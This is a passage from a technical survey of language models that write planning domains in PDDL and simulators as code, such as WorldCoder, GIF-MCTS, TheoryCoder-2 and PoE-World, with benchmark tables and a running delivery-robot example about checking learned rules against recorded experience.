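| GPT-5 nano | 46% | 66% | 30 of 160 | 46 of 160 |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 44% | 51% | 13 of 160 | 22 of 160 |

GPT-5 mini's 11% (17 of 160) is for writing whole domains, while the 25% that LLaMA-2 70B achieved two years earlier is for single actions. If a model gets each action right 25% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four actions of a small domain right 0.4% of the time. By that standard the newer models are much better, but they are still far from reliable. Without feedback, GPT-5 mini wrote a fully equivalent block-stacking domain, the best-known example in the field, in 4 of 20 runs. On one of the two Pac-Man domains, the three models together got a perfect score once in 420 runs.

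No kind of feedback was best everywhere. Combining landmarks with known plans sometimes did worse than either alone, and a search that tried several feedback messages and kept the most promising domain often beat random choice but sometimes lost to it. With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5 mini got a perfect score at least once on every domain. To benefit from this, a user would have to recognise which generated domain was perfect, which requires the correct domain or something close to it.

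Laule and colleagues measured success more practically. They gave models an abstract description of a domain and a problem, had them write a file for each, and ran the resulting plan in a simulator that the models never saw. The test had 106 problems from four domains: the towers of Hanoi, lifts, satellites and the coloured rings.

| Model | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
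|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |

The fourth column counts plans that are valid under the model's own files but fail when something other than those files determines the outcomes. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 9 of the 104 plans failed, and with Gemma 4, 31 of 96 did. Each combination ran only once, so small differences mean little.

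The same DeepSeek model solved 79 of the 106 problems when it wrote the plan itself, without PDDL. Two earlier systems that write PDDL in a fixed sequence of steps solved 48 and 37 with that model. Writing a domain was therefore worse than planning directly unless the model could choose which check to run and revise the files repeatedly. The planner helped on large problems. Direct step-by-step planning produced no working plans for problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the set.

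A working plan is weaker evidence that the action rules are correct than an equivalent domain is. The unguarded delivery file produces a working plan on every dry day, which is 70% of days, so it would score 70% on a test that counts working plans. PDDLCoder's 95 successes show only that the rules were good enough for those 95 plans. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 on problem files and reports separate results for whether a file passes the operational checks and whether it matches the benchmark's version. Most of the other models in the 2026 studies are small or open, so the rates for the best models of late 2026 could be considerably higher.

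### Language models as judges of domains

If a language model could reliably recognise false rules, checking them would not require the correct domain, known plans or an expert. In an early test by Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote domains, and an unnamed language model compared each one with its description to judge whether it contained errors of content. Human annotators judged the same domains.

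The model was right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It found 45% of the faulty domains, and 56% of the domains it flagged were faulty. It would get these figures if, for example, it flagged 9 of 20 faulty domains and 7 of 20 sound ones. Its agreement with the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hu and colleagues concluded that researchers should not follow some earlier studies in relying on language models to grade generated domains.

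By 2026 this had changed, at least for a related task. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) used 12 well-known domains in which other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. A language model proposed repairs from the damaged file alone, and the paper scores them by F1 against the true repairs.

GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.38, the best model released in 2025 scored 0.53, and GLM 5.2 (June 2026) scored 0.85, or 0.87 with more reasoning. A conventional repair program scored 0.49. Given plans that should work and plans that should fail, it finds the smallest set of changes that produces those results. It doesn't use the meanings of names, so if removing any one of three preconditions would satisfy the tests, it picks one arbitrarily. A language model can infer from the names that a robot must hold a key to unlock a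 door.

The conventional program is designed to satisfy every test. GLM 5.2's best set of repairs satisfied 82% of the tests on average, and 6% on a card-game domain called Thoughtful. Giving the models the test plans raised the best average to 92%, achieved by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but left Thoughtful at 6%. With the plans, GLM 5.2's repairs matched the true repairs less closely, perhaps because the plans are long and take up much of the model's context window. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest combining the two methods, with the language model ranking plausible repairs and the conventional program guaranteeing that the tests pass.

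The 0.87 figure may overstate how reliably a language model can check its own rules, for two reasons. The 12 domains are public, so a model may have memorized the undamaged versions, as the researchers warn. Random damage is also probably easier to detect than the errors language models make. For example, it may leave a rule in which a robot puts down a block that it isn't holding. The errors in Hu and colleagues' test came from a model that judged its own rules plausible, and another model trained on similar text may judge them plausible too.

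The repair task also covers only errors in the rules. The models could add or remove existing predicates but not introduce new ones. If the delivery file declares `(corridor-dry)` and no rule uses it, a model may well add it to the rule for the short route. But if the file has no predicate for the condition of the floor, no permitted repair can make the file match the building.

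## Writing a simulator as code

PDDL's preconditions and effects can describe handing over a parcel, but predicting where a bouncing ball will land takes arithmetic, which a general-purpose language such as Python can do. Since 2024, researchers have had language models write *code world models*, programs that take a state and an action and compute the next state and the reward. A planner can run such a program thousands of times to compare courses of action before the agent acts.

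The systems in this section compare a program with a record of what happened when an agent acted, and the language model corrects the program until it matches the record. The tests in the previous section mostly compared a PDDL file with known plans, its description or another file.

### The write, test and repair loop

In outline, an agent of this kind works as follows:

```
records = results of a few random actions
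program = empty

repeat:
    while program mispredicts some record and budget remains:
        show the language model the program and the mispredicted records
        program = the language model's corrected version
    plan = best course of action that the planner finds inside program
    carry out the first action of plan
    add (state, action, next state, reward) to records
```

The language model works only in the inner loop. Checking the records and planning are ordinary computation.

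Training a neural network involves following a gradient, which shows how to adjust each of the network's numbers slightly to reduce its errors. A program has no gradient, because a slight change to its text usually breaks it, so the language model has to read the errors and propose a whole correction. *PatchWorld* (2026) refers to "gradient-free optimization" of executable world models in its subtitle.

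Suppose the delivery robot has worked for a week, always on dry floors, and the language model has written this program:

```
def step(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    new["parcel"] = "delivered"
    if action == "short_route":
        return new, 10
    if action == "long_route":
        return new, 7
```

It matches every record, and the planner prefers 10 to 7. On the next Tuesday the floor is wet, and the robot takes the short route and breaks the parcel. The new record has a wet floor, green walls, the short route, a broken parcel and a reward of −10. The program had predicted a delivered parcel and a reward of 10. The language model receives the program and this record, and it adds a branch:

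```
    if action == "short_route":
        if state["floor"] == "wet":
            new["parcel"] = "broken"
            return new, -10
        return new, 10
```

On the next wet day the planner compares −10 with 7 and sends the robot the long way. The repair cost one parcel.

Other repairs would also match the record, such as a branch for green walls, or one for Tuesdays if the log has no other Tuesday. The language model chooses the floor because of its general knowledge about slipping. If a loose wheel broke the parcel and the floor is harmless rubber, the same knowledge leads the model to write the false rule from the end of the first section, and the loop will not correct it.

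If the log leaves out the floor, two records may have the same state and action but different results, and no program of this kind can match both. If the log includes the date, the language model can remove the mismatch by adding a branch for that one date, but that branch won't help predict future results.

### WorldCoder and the preference for reachable rewards

Two groups developed the loop independently in the first half of 2024. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that gathers its own records. A state is a list of objects with names, positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked. GPT-4 writes one Python function for the transitions and another for the reward, which depends on a goal stated in plain language. The agent acts at random for at least 10 steps, then follows its planner but still takes a random action 5% of the time.

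WorldCoder requires more of a program than agreement with the records. The program must also imply that the agent can get a reward. If $s_0$ is the starting state, $\hat T$ the transition function and $\hat R$ the reward function for the current goal, there must be actions $a_1,\dots,a_\ell$ such that

$$s_i=\hat T(s_{i-1},a_i)\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \hat R(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)=(r,\text{done})\ \text{ with } r>0.$$

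Tang and colleagues call this optimism. Suppose an agent has to open a door with a key it has never found. Its records don't show what earns a reward, so the language model has to invent a reward, perhaps for touching the key. The planner then sends the agent to the key. The agent earns nothing for touching it, and this new record contradicts the program, but the agent now has the key.

A search rule called REx picks which of the earlier programs to correct next. It favours programs with a high score and programs that it has rarely tried to correct. The score is

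$$h=\frac{n_{\text{fit}}+\mathbf{1}[\text{every record fits}]\; n_{\text{reach}}}{N+M},$$

where $n_{\text{fit}}$ is the number of records that the program predicts correctly out of $N$, and $n_{\text{reach}}$ is the number of starting situations, out of $M$, from which it implies a way to a reward. With 40 records and 2 starting situations, a program that fits 38 records scores 38/42, or 0.90, whatever it implies about rewards. One that fits all 40 but offers no way to a reward scores 0.95.

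Tang and colleagues also prove that such an agent reaches its goal after at most $D(K+1)$ actions. Here $D$ is the greatest number of steps between any two states, and $K$ is the size of the largest set of records in which, for each record, some program fits all the others but not that one. With $D=20$ and $K=5$, the limit is 120 actions. Each attempt either succeeds or produces a record that rules out more programs, and at most $K$ records can do so. The proof assumes a perfect planner, true rules that lie within the set of possible programs, and a language model that always finds a program meeting both requirements.

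In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder had a usable program after 50 actions, which also worked on levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, an agent whose language model reasons about each move before choosing it, solved 15% of the basic levels. WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens, which cost $15, to write its program and then needed no more calls to GPT-4. WorldCoder still failed on levels with five or more boxes, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner.

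GPT-4's training data certainly covered Sokoban, so the researchers added pairs of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. The agent learned to use these too. In AlfWorld, the household simulator described earlier, it wrote more than 250 lines of code. It usually solved a task in its first episode after about 20 exploratory steps. It solved no tasks without the optimism requirement.

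Optimism only requires that some reward be reachable. The delivery robot's program with the false rule about rubber floors meets this requirement, because the long route gives a reward of 7. Only the random actions would take the robot down the wet corridor. The floor is wet on about 110 days a year, so if the robot picks a route at random on 5% of those days, and half of those picks are the short route, it tries the corridor about three times a year. That would probably reveal the mistake, but not quickly.

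### Code World Models and tree search

Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, worked from a fixed set of recordings. The language model also receives a description of the environment, much like a game manual. In most environments the recordings were ten episodes of at most 100 steps, five with random actions and five with mediocre play. The program's accuracy on the $N$ recorded steps is

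$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tfrac13\mathbf{1}[s'_i=\hat s'_i]+\tfrac13\mathbf{1}[r_i=\hat r_i]+\tfrac13\mathbf{1}[d_i=\hat d_i]\right),$$

so each step gives a third of a point for the next state, a third for the reward and a third for whether the episode ended.

Their search method, GIF-MCTS, builds a tree whose nodes are complete programs. It has three ways of making a new program from an old one:

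- *Generate* keeps the opening lines, two more at each level of the tree, and has the language model write the rest afresh.
- *Improve* shows the language model the whole program with one wrong prediction and the correct answer.
- *Fix* is for programs that crash, and shows the error message. A program that still crashes after three attempts is abandoned.

The search then gives priority to branches that have produced accurate programs or that it has barely explored. WorldCoder writes one program from scratch and then only refines it. Dainese and colleagues think GIF-MCTS does better because its programs are more varied, and a version without the generate step did worse.

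They tested both search rules on 18 standard environments. The table gives each program's accuracy and its return, scaled so that 0 is the return from random actions and 1 is the return from the same planner using the real environment as its model.

| Language model and search rule | Calls | Accuracy, discrete actions | Return, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return, continuous actions |
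|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GIF-MCTS | 50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, WorldCoder's rule | 50 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS | 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, WorldCoder's rule | 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The WorldCoder rows come from Dainese and colleagues' own implementation of its first published version, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between the two kinds of environment is much larger. The continuous ones are mostly simulated bodies with many joints, and neither language model could write their physics from a description and ten episodes. For the two hardest, which simulate a humanoid, Llama 3 never produced a program that ran. A conventional learning method given the same recordings did better than the programs on the continuous environments. Dainese and colleagues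 suggest letting the programs call an existing physics simulator.

### Code or a language model as the simulator

A language model can also act as the world model itself by reading a description of the state and the action and writing what happens next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of both approaches, lists several advantages of code: it gives the same result every time, anyone can rerun and inspect it, and the language model is no longer needed once the program is written.

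Simulators written as code are also faster. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes calling a language model at every planning step as very slow, and Dainese and colleagues measured their programs as four to six orders of magnitude faster. If a call takes one second, a planner that checks 10,000 steps needs almost three hours with the language model and a tenth of a second with a program five orders of magnitude faster. Writing the program still requires language model calls, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) warns that these can be expensive when an agent keeps rewriting it.

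But a program covers only one environment and only the facts in its state. If somebody leaves a ladder across the short route, a program whose state doesn't include ladders still predicts a normal delivery. A language model that reads about the ladder can take it into account, though it may get the consequence wrong or give a different answer when asked again.

Some systems combine code with a learned model. In *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), a language model predicts the next observation, and rules written as code check the prediction and suggest corrections to the agent. In *Code World Model* (2026), an agent keeps the state of a visual world in a program, and a separate video model turns that state into images.

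### TheoryCoder-2

WorldCoder's planner searches through single moves, which becomes slow when a task takes many of them. TheoryCoder, a 2025 system by Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, put a PDDL domain above the Python program, much as the robots in an earlier section planned at two levels. People wrote the PDDL. In its successor, TheoryCoder-2, which Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, the language model writes it. The procedure has six steps:

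1. From the first observation and a prompt with the goal and some worked examples, GPT-4o writes the PDDL files.
2. The agent takes some random actions, and GPT-4o writes a Python transition program from the results.
3. For each PDDL predicate, GPT-4o writes a Python function that reads the raw state and returns true or false.
4. A classical planner finds a sequence of abstract actions, such as picking up a key and then opening a door.
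5. For each abstract action, a search inside the Python program looks for a series of moves after which the predicate functions confirm the action's effects.
6. The agent makes the moves. If the last effect does not hold, GPT-4o corrects the transition program wherever it predicted wrongly, and the agent explores and plans again.

Splitting the search greatly reduces the computation. With four moves available in a grid world, there are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, sequences of 20 moves. If the abstract plan divides the 20 moves into four stages of five, each stage has $4^5=1{,}024$ sequences, or 4,096 for all four. A good search skips positions it has already visited, so the real difference is smaller, but it still grows with the length of the task.

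The abstract actions have to be the right size. An action as small as "move one square" leaves all the planning to the upper planner, while one as large as "win the game" leaves it all to the lower search. Ahmed and colleagues write that the worked examples in the prompt were crucial for getting this right, and that current models find it hard on their own. The examples are deliberately simple and come from an unrelated toy problem, such as an action "eat" with the precondition "not eaten" and the effect "eaten". None of their experiments removes the examples, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The examples also matter for judging how independent such a system is, since a person still shows it what a useful abstraction looks like.

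The tests followed a curriculum, a sequence of games ordered by difficulty, and the agent could reuse what it had learned. It first learned an action for moving to a place in a labyrinth, then reused it in a maze and in Sokoban. In two levels of BabyAI, it learned to pick up a key and to unlock a door, and three larger levels required both. Five levels of MiniHack, a dungeon game, formed a separate curriculum. The table shows how many thousands of tokens each agent used, which I added up from the paper's figures for single levels.

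| Agent | Labyrinth, maze and Sokoban | BabyAI, one skill (2 levels) | BabyAI, combined skills (3 levels) | MiniHack (5 levels) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoryCoder-2 | 48 | 42 | 7 | 25 | 122 |
| TheoryCoder-2 without the curriculum | 51 | 42 | 135 | 41 | 268 |
| TheoryCoder-2 without code | 58 | 48 | 161 | 75 | 342 |
| o4-mini, choosing the moves itself | 11 | 8 | 121 | 17 | 157 |
| LLM+P, with both PDDL files written by o4-mini | 79 | 71 | 156 | 138 | 443 |
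| WorldCoder | 132 | 116 | 360 | 70 | 678 |

The paper reports lower totals for WorldCoder (438,000) and the version without code (267,000), which do not match its per-level figures.

Every agent solved the first three games and the two single-skill levels, and o4-mini used the fewest tokens. On the three levels that combined skills, TheoryCoder-2 was the only agent to solve two, and no agent solved the third. TheoryCoder-2 needed about 2,000 tokens for each, because it already had the abstractions. It used no tokens on the three MiniHack levels after the first. WorldCoder also reused its program there but failed on the hardest level, where the agent must find a wand and shoot a monster. TheoryCoder-2 learned to do all of this as one abstract action, "attack".

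Ahmed and colleagues tested two variants of TheoryCoder-2, one that has no curriculum and starts every level with blank files, and one that writes its abstractions and plans in ordinary words instead of code. They report that both solved about as many levels as the full system but used two to three times as many tokens. The version without code often mixed small details of movement into its abstract plans. So in these games the library of abstractions mainly saves tokens. How much it saves depends on the sequence of tasks, and the researchers chose one in which later levels reuse earlier skills. A robot that faces unrelated tasks would have to write the files again for each one.

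TheoryCoder-2 also looks better when compared on time than on tokens. With high reasoning effort, o4-mini often took about three minutes to answer on the combined levels, while the classical planner usually finished within a second. But o4-mini with low effort was as fast as TheoryCoder-2.

The functions that connect the two levels were fragile. In BabyAI, the state at first described an open door as an object named "open_door" and a closed one as "closed_door". GPT-4o then wrote functions that wrongly assumed, for example, that a door disappears from the state when it opens. When the researchers described every door as one object with the properties "closed" and "locked", the functions were consistently correct. Both versions contained the same facts, so an error like this can come from how a person named the state rather than from missing observations.

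The loop also repairs only the transition program. GPT-4o writes the PDDL from the first observation, and Ahmed and colleagues expect that unfamiliar environments will need a way to correct it by trial and error. An accurate lower-level model can hide some errors in the PDDL. If the PDDL wrongly allows the short route on wet days, the lower-level search may still find the long route, because it accepts any moves that deliver the parcel. The robot then succeeds even though its abstract plan relied on the short route.

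### Chance and many separate rules

The programs so far are deterministic, so they predict one result for each state and action. If the robot drops one parcel in fifty on a dry tile floor, no deterministic program can match all of the robot's records. The repair loop keeps sending the language model a mismatch that has no explanation, and each attempt to remove it adds a false rule.

A second difficulty is writing a large enough program. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested WorldCoder on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects a key. WorldCoder wrote a program of fewer than 100 lines that let the player "fly" around the map and included bullets, which the game doesn't have.

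PoE-World replaces the single program with hundreds of small ones, called experts. One may state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left by two units. Each expert gives a probability for every possible next observation $o'$, given the history of observations and actions $h$, and the model multiplies them:

$$p(o'\mid h)\ \propto\ \prod_i p_i(o'\mid h)^{\theta_i}.$$

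An expert that has no prediction to make gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't change the combined prediction. The weight $\theta_i$ sets how strongly expert $i$ affects that prediction.

Suppose one expert gives the delivery robot's short route a 90% chance of success, and a second expert, which applies only on wet floors, gives it 10%. If their weights are 1 and 2, the scores on a wet floor are $0.9\times0.1^2=0.009$ for success and $0.1\times0.9^2=0.081$ for a broken parcel. The probability of success is therefore 0.009 / 0.090, or 10%. On a dry floor only the first expert applies, so the probability is 90%.

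The language model writes the experts from short stretches of recorded play, and a standard optimiser then sets their weights to make the recorded play as probable as possible. Experts whose weights fall below a threshold are deleted, so nobody has to find a false rule inside a long program and rewrite it. The world model for Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines.

PoE-World received fewer than 1,000 frames of demonstration, which never included a reward, and took at most 3,000 further steps. It collected the key in Montezuma's Revenge and in a rearranged version of the game. WorldCoder did not, and neither did PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after 20 million steps. In Pong, where scores range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best), PoE-World scored −12 and WorldCoder −17. PPO scored −21 after 100,000 steps but 17 after 20 million, far better than PoE-World. PoE-World also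 needs a program that turns each frame into a list of objects, and the researchers tested only two games because they had to adjust that program by hand for each one.

### States that the agent cannot fully see

The agent often lacks a fact that matters. The usual formal model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a probability for each state it might be in. In the standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can listen before it opens a door, and what it hears indicates the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time.

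Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, have a language model write four short programs for such a problem: one each for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the reward. The programs can draw random numbers. A test for exact agreement with the records would be useless here, so the researchers measure coverage, the share of records to which the program gives a probability above zero:

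$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal D|}\mathbf{1}\big[P(y_i\mid x_i)>0\big].$$

They tried measures that compare the probabilities themselves, but these led to more overfitting and gave the language model less usable feedback.

Coverage is a weak test because it doesn't distinguish likely events from rare ones. Suppose the delivery robot can't see the corridor and has a moisture sensor that is right 85% of the time. If the sensor reads dry, the chance of a wet floor is $0.3\times0.15\,/\,(0.3\times0.15+0.7\times0.85)$, or 7%. The short route is then worth 8.6, so the robot takes it. If the sensor reads wet, the robot takes the long route. It earns 8.0 a day on average. Now suppose the language model has written a program in which the sensor is right 60% of the time. After a dry reading, the chance of a wet floor is now calculated as 22% and the short route looks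 worth 5.6. The robot therefore always takes the long route and earns 7 a day, even though this program and one with the correct 85% both have 100% coverage.

Curtis and colleagues gave their agent ten human demonstrations and assumed that it learns the full state after each episode. It matched or beat the alternatives on two classic problems and five grid worlds. A language model that chose each move itself often got stuck in endless loops, even though it had seen examples of collisions. Both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience contributed. An agent that learned only from its own experience rarely found out what the key was for, because random moves seldom use it.

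Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, returned to a single program, this time for Atari games in which the same screen can correspond to different internal states. They select the most informative recorded steps, such as those where an object appears or two objects touch. A language model receives these steps and a file describing the game's layout and controls, then writes a complete simulator. A second language model plays the game, and before each decision it gets a preview of where every action would lead.

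In Montezuma's Revenge, the preview for the chosen action put the player on exactly the right pixel 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World's previews. The agent reached five of eight intermediate goals. The comparison puts PoE-World at a disadvantage, since Piriyakulkij and colleagues designed it to make approximate predictions, and Dong and colleagues replaced its planner because it was too slow. PoE-World predicted random play better in one game, Alien.

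Dong and colleagues also tried a repair loop, but the gains varied between language models and did not justify the extra time, so their main results use programs written in a single round. In Dainese and colleagues' experiments, more attempts helped. GPT-4 Turbo's program for a small monster-fighting game went from 71% accuracy after 10 calls to 100% after 50. The results may differ because of how fully the records determine the program. If the records don't show the cause of a mistake, rereading them may not help the model fix it.

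### Planners and errors in their favour

Accuracy on the records can be a poor guide to how well an agent will do with a program. Suppose a building has nine open routes worth 7 each and a tenth that ends at a wall and is worth nothing. A program that omits the wall and predicts 10 for the tenth route is right about nine routes in ten, but a planner that picks the highest prediction will choose the tenth every time. If the program had instead put a wall across one of the open routes, the planner would have taken another and lost nothing. Planners are therefore drawn to errors that make an action look better than it is, and the more options they compare, the more chances they have to pick one.

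In the delivery robot example, a program can score high on accuracy and low on return. Suppose the robot tried the short route on a wet floor three times in a log of 100 deliveries, and the program predicts that the short route always succeeds. On those three records, the program gets the next state and the reward wrong but the end of the episode right, so its accuracy by Dainese and colleagues' formula is 98%. A robot that plans with this program takes the short route every day and earns 4, while choosing routes at random would earn 5.5 and the best policy earns 9.1. The program's score on their scale for returns is therefore $(4-5.5)/(9.1-5.5)$, or −0.42.

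Dainese and colleagues observed such a gap. In the monster-fighting game, planning with a program that was 58% accurate earned slightly less than random play, planning with one that was 71% accurate earned 0.31, and only the perfect program matched the real environment. They often trace the gap to the opposite error, where the program fails to predict that an episode ends in success because the recordings contain few successes. The planner then has no reward to aim for.

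An agent that acts can correct some of these errors. If a program predicts too good a result for an action, the planner tries the action, and the disappointing result becomes a record that the next repair must match. If the prediction is too pessimistic, the planner avoids the action and gets no such record. In Curtis and colleagues' grid world with lava, an agent that learned only from demonstrations walked into the lava, because the demonstrators had never touched it and the program did not include death. The full agent could learn from its own failures that lava is deadly. WorldCoder's optimism requirement uses this effect deliberately by making the program predict a reward, so that the agent will go and check. Failures do little harm in a game that restarts after each death, and Mind-Studio's agent even returns to its last confirmed success when it gets stuck. The delivery robot, however,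 loses a parcel each time it learns this way.

Another approach is to keep the planner away from impossible states, which PoE-World does by adding constraints on what scenes can occur. In Montezuma's Revenge, the planner succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts with the constraints and 2 of 9 without. In the rearranged game, it succeeded in 4 and 2. The share of correctly predicted observations hardly changed (31% with constraints and 30% without in the original game). With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference in success, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues plausibly suggest that the constraints make bad predictions good enough for a long plan without making them correct.

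Dong and colleagues measure the problem more directly by scoring the previews twice, once over all the actions the planner could have taken and once over those it took. A much lower second score would suggest that the planner tends to choose the actions that the program gets wrong.

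## Checking a written model against recorded experience

The systems in the previous section correct a program until it matches the agent's records. They compare the two with a *replay check*, which runs the recorded actions through the written model and reports every step where the prediction differs from what the agent observed. The check needs no expert, correct reference model or further interaction with the environment. One mismatch can show that the model is wrong, but a replay with no mismatches is harder to interpret because the result depends on which actions the log contains.

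### Replaying from the start

The simplest replay check takes each recorded step separately. It gives the program the recorded state and action, then compares the predicted next state with the recorded one. A stricter check gives the program only the first state and the list of actions, so the program must predict every later state from its own predictions. Suppose the delivery robot's program leaves out the battery charge that a ramp uses up. The step-by-step check finds an error only on the ramp. In the stricter check, the predicted charge is also too high at every step after the ramp, and the program may predict a delivery on a day when the real robot ran out of charge.

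*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) applies the stricter version to computer games. For every recorded attempt at a level, the program must rebuild the starting situation, draw it as a 64 by 64 grid of cells, and then apply the recorded actions. After each action that doesn't end the attempt, all 4,096 cells must match the recorded screen. The program must also be right about whether the attempt is still running, won or lost. It can keep variables that never appear on the screen, such as a timer. The check tests these indirectly, because a wrong timer will usually put something in the wrong cell eventually.

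A second verifier in the same study runs the planner on each completed level and executes the resulting plan inside the written model. This test is weaker because, like VAL in the PDDL section, it checks a plan against the rules used to produce it, so a plan that relies on a false rule can pass.

### What a clean result is worth

The rule that the short route always succeeds is false in the building where the floor is wet on 30% of days. If the log contains $n$ trips by the short route on randomly chosen days, the rule still matches every record with probability $0.7^n$, the chance that the floor was dry on every trip. The table also gives this chance for a month when the floor is wet on one day in ten, and for a rarer problem, such as a fire door that is locked on one day in a hundred.

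| Short-route trips in the log | Wet on 30% of days | Wet on 10% of days | Door locked on 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | practically never | 0.5% | 61% |

Nine trips are enough to bring the chance of missing the wet floor below 5%. For the locked door it takes 299.

Long-route trips don't count towards $n$. The false rule makes no prediction about the long route, so a log of a thousand long-route deliveries matches it perfectly. Five hundred short-route trips would also contain no evidence against the rule if a careful person made them only on dry days, because that person avoided the cases that would have shown it to be false. The severity of a replay check therefore depends on the number of records on which the model and a plausible alternative make different predictions, and the total number of records is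 a poor guide to it.

The same arithmetic shows how much a run of successful trips should change someone's mind. Suppose an engineer initially thinks it equally likely that wet floors break parcels and that they are harmless. After five successful short-route trips on random days, with the floor's condition unrecorded, the probability that wet floors break parcels falls from 50% to 14% (0.168 / 1.168). After ten, it falls to 3%. A thousand long-route trips would instead leave it at 50%.

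Records that the language model has already used to repair the program are weaker evidence of the program's accuracy than new records. If the language model has seen a broken parcel and added a branch for it, the program will match that record on the next replay whether or not the branch reflects the real cause. A prediction made before the trip is a better test. Rodionov's games provide some of these tests, because each new level usually extends the rules of the earlier ones, and a program that fits only the levels so far will often fail on the next one.

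Old records are still useful for checking revisions. When a language model rewrites a long program to fix one error, it can easily break a rule that was correct. Replaying the whole log will catch this if the log covers that rule.

### How exact the match should be

Requiring an exact match on every cell may force a program to predict useless details. To reproduce the camera image, a program for the delivery robot would have to predict the wall colour of the next corridor, which the conditions in the first section allow the robot to ignore. Rodionov lists effort spent on incidental visual details among the risks of exact replay. The verifier therefore lets the agent patch a picture it can't explain, but it prints a warning each time, and the prompt describes the patch as a sign that a rule is missing.

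The alternative is to compare only the facts that the state abstraction includes. This takes less computation, but a mismatch doesn't show which fact the abstraction left out. Comparing whole images keeps the omitted details available. In Rodionov's games, for example, the agent can look back at the recorded screens and notice a detail that it had taken for decoration.

Exact matching also requires a deterministic world. In these games, the same actions from the same start always give the same result. For the robot that drops one parcel in fifty on dry tile, the check has to compare frequencies instead. If the true rate is 2%, five or more broken parcels in 100 trips will happen by chance about one time in twenty, so that record would be only moderate evidence against the 2% rule.

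### Preferring the simpler program

A program that stores the log and looks up each answer passes every replay check, and it is useless on the first day that isn't in the log. Rodionov's prompt forbids the agent to load recorded observations into the model, but a program can memorise in less obvious ways, for example through a branch for each date on which a parcel broke. The usual remedy is to prefer the simpler of two programs that fit the records equally well. A formal version, called minimum description length, chooses the program $M$ that minimises

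$$L(M)+L(D\mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the program and $L(D\mid M)$ is the length of the corrections that it needs in order to reproduce the records $D$.

Suppose the log has 100 short-route trips, of which the 30 on wet days failed, and that each rule or correction takes one line. A program that always predicts success needs one line plus 30 corrections. A program with a second rule for wet floors needs two lines and no corrections. A program with a separate rule for each date needs 100 lines. The wet-floor program has the shortest total, and it is also the one that will predict next month's trips correctly.

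Rather than compute such a score, Rodionov had a controlling program ask the agent for simplifications whenever the agent finished or failed a level. On the first level and early in the second, the agent got one short prompt. Later it got four in a row: three increasingly broad reviews of the model's concepts and rules, then a request to simplify the planner. One of them reads, "Assume the real game mechanics are simpler than the current implementation." They ask the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, move facts about a single level into a separate list, and test each simpler idea against the recorded screens.

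These prompts also instruct the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence does not require, which can discard what the language model knew before there were any data. In the delivery robot example, suppose the language model wrote the wet-floor branch from general knowledge, and the log covers ten short-route trips in a dry month, none of them on a wet floor. The two-line program with the branch and the one-line program without it both pass the replay check, so under these prompts the agent should delete the branch.

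Whether deleting the branch helps or hurts depends on the building. If wet floors are slippery, the robot takes the short route on the next wet day, breaks a parcel and ends up 17 worse off than on the long route. The repair loop can then put the branch back. If the floor is rubber, the deletion removes a false rule that the robot would never have tested, and the robot gains 3 on every wet day from then on. Six wet days on rubber gain 18, which is more than the 17 lost by breaking one parcel on a slippery floor, so the deletion can be a reasonable gamble if losing a parcel is tolerable. It would be a bad gamble if the mistake sent the robot down a staircase.

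Simplifying too early carries another risk, which Rodionov had anticipated. An agent that only half understands a game may merge two different rules, and a short record may not reveal the mistake. The prompts also assume that the true rules are simple. This is safe for puzzles designed for people to solve, but less so for an office building, which was not designed to have few rules.

### Four agents on 25 games

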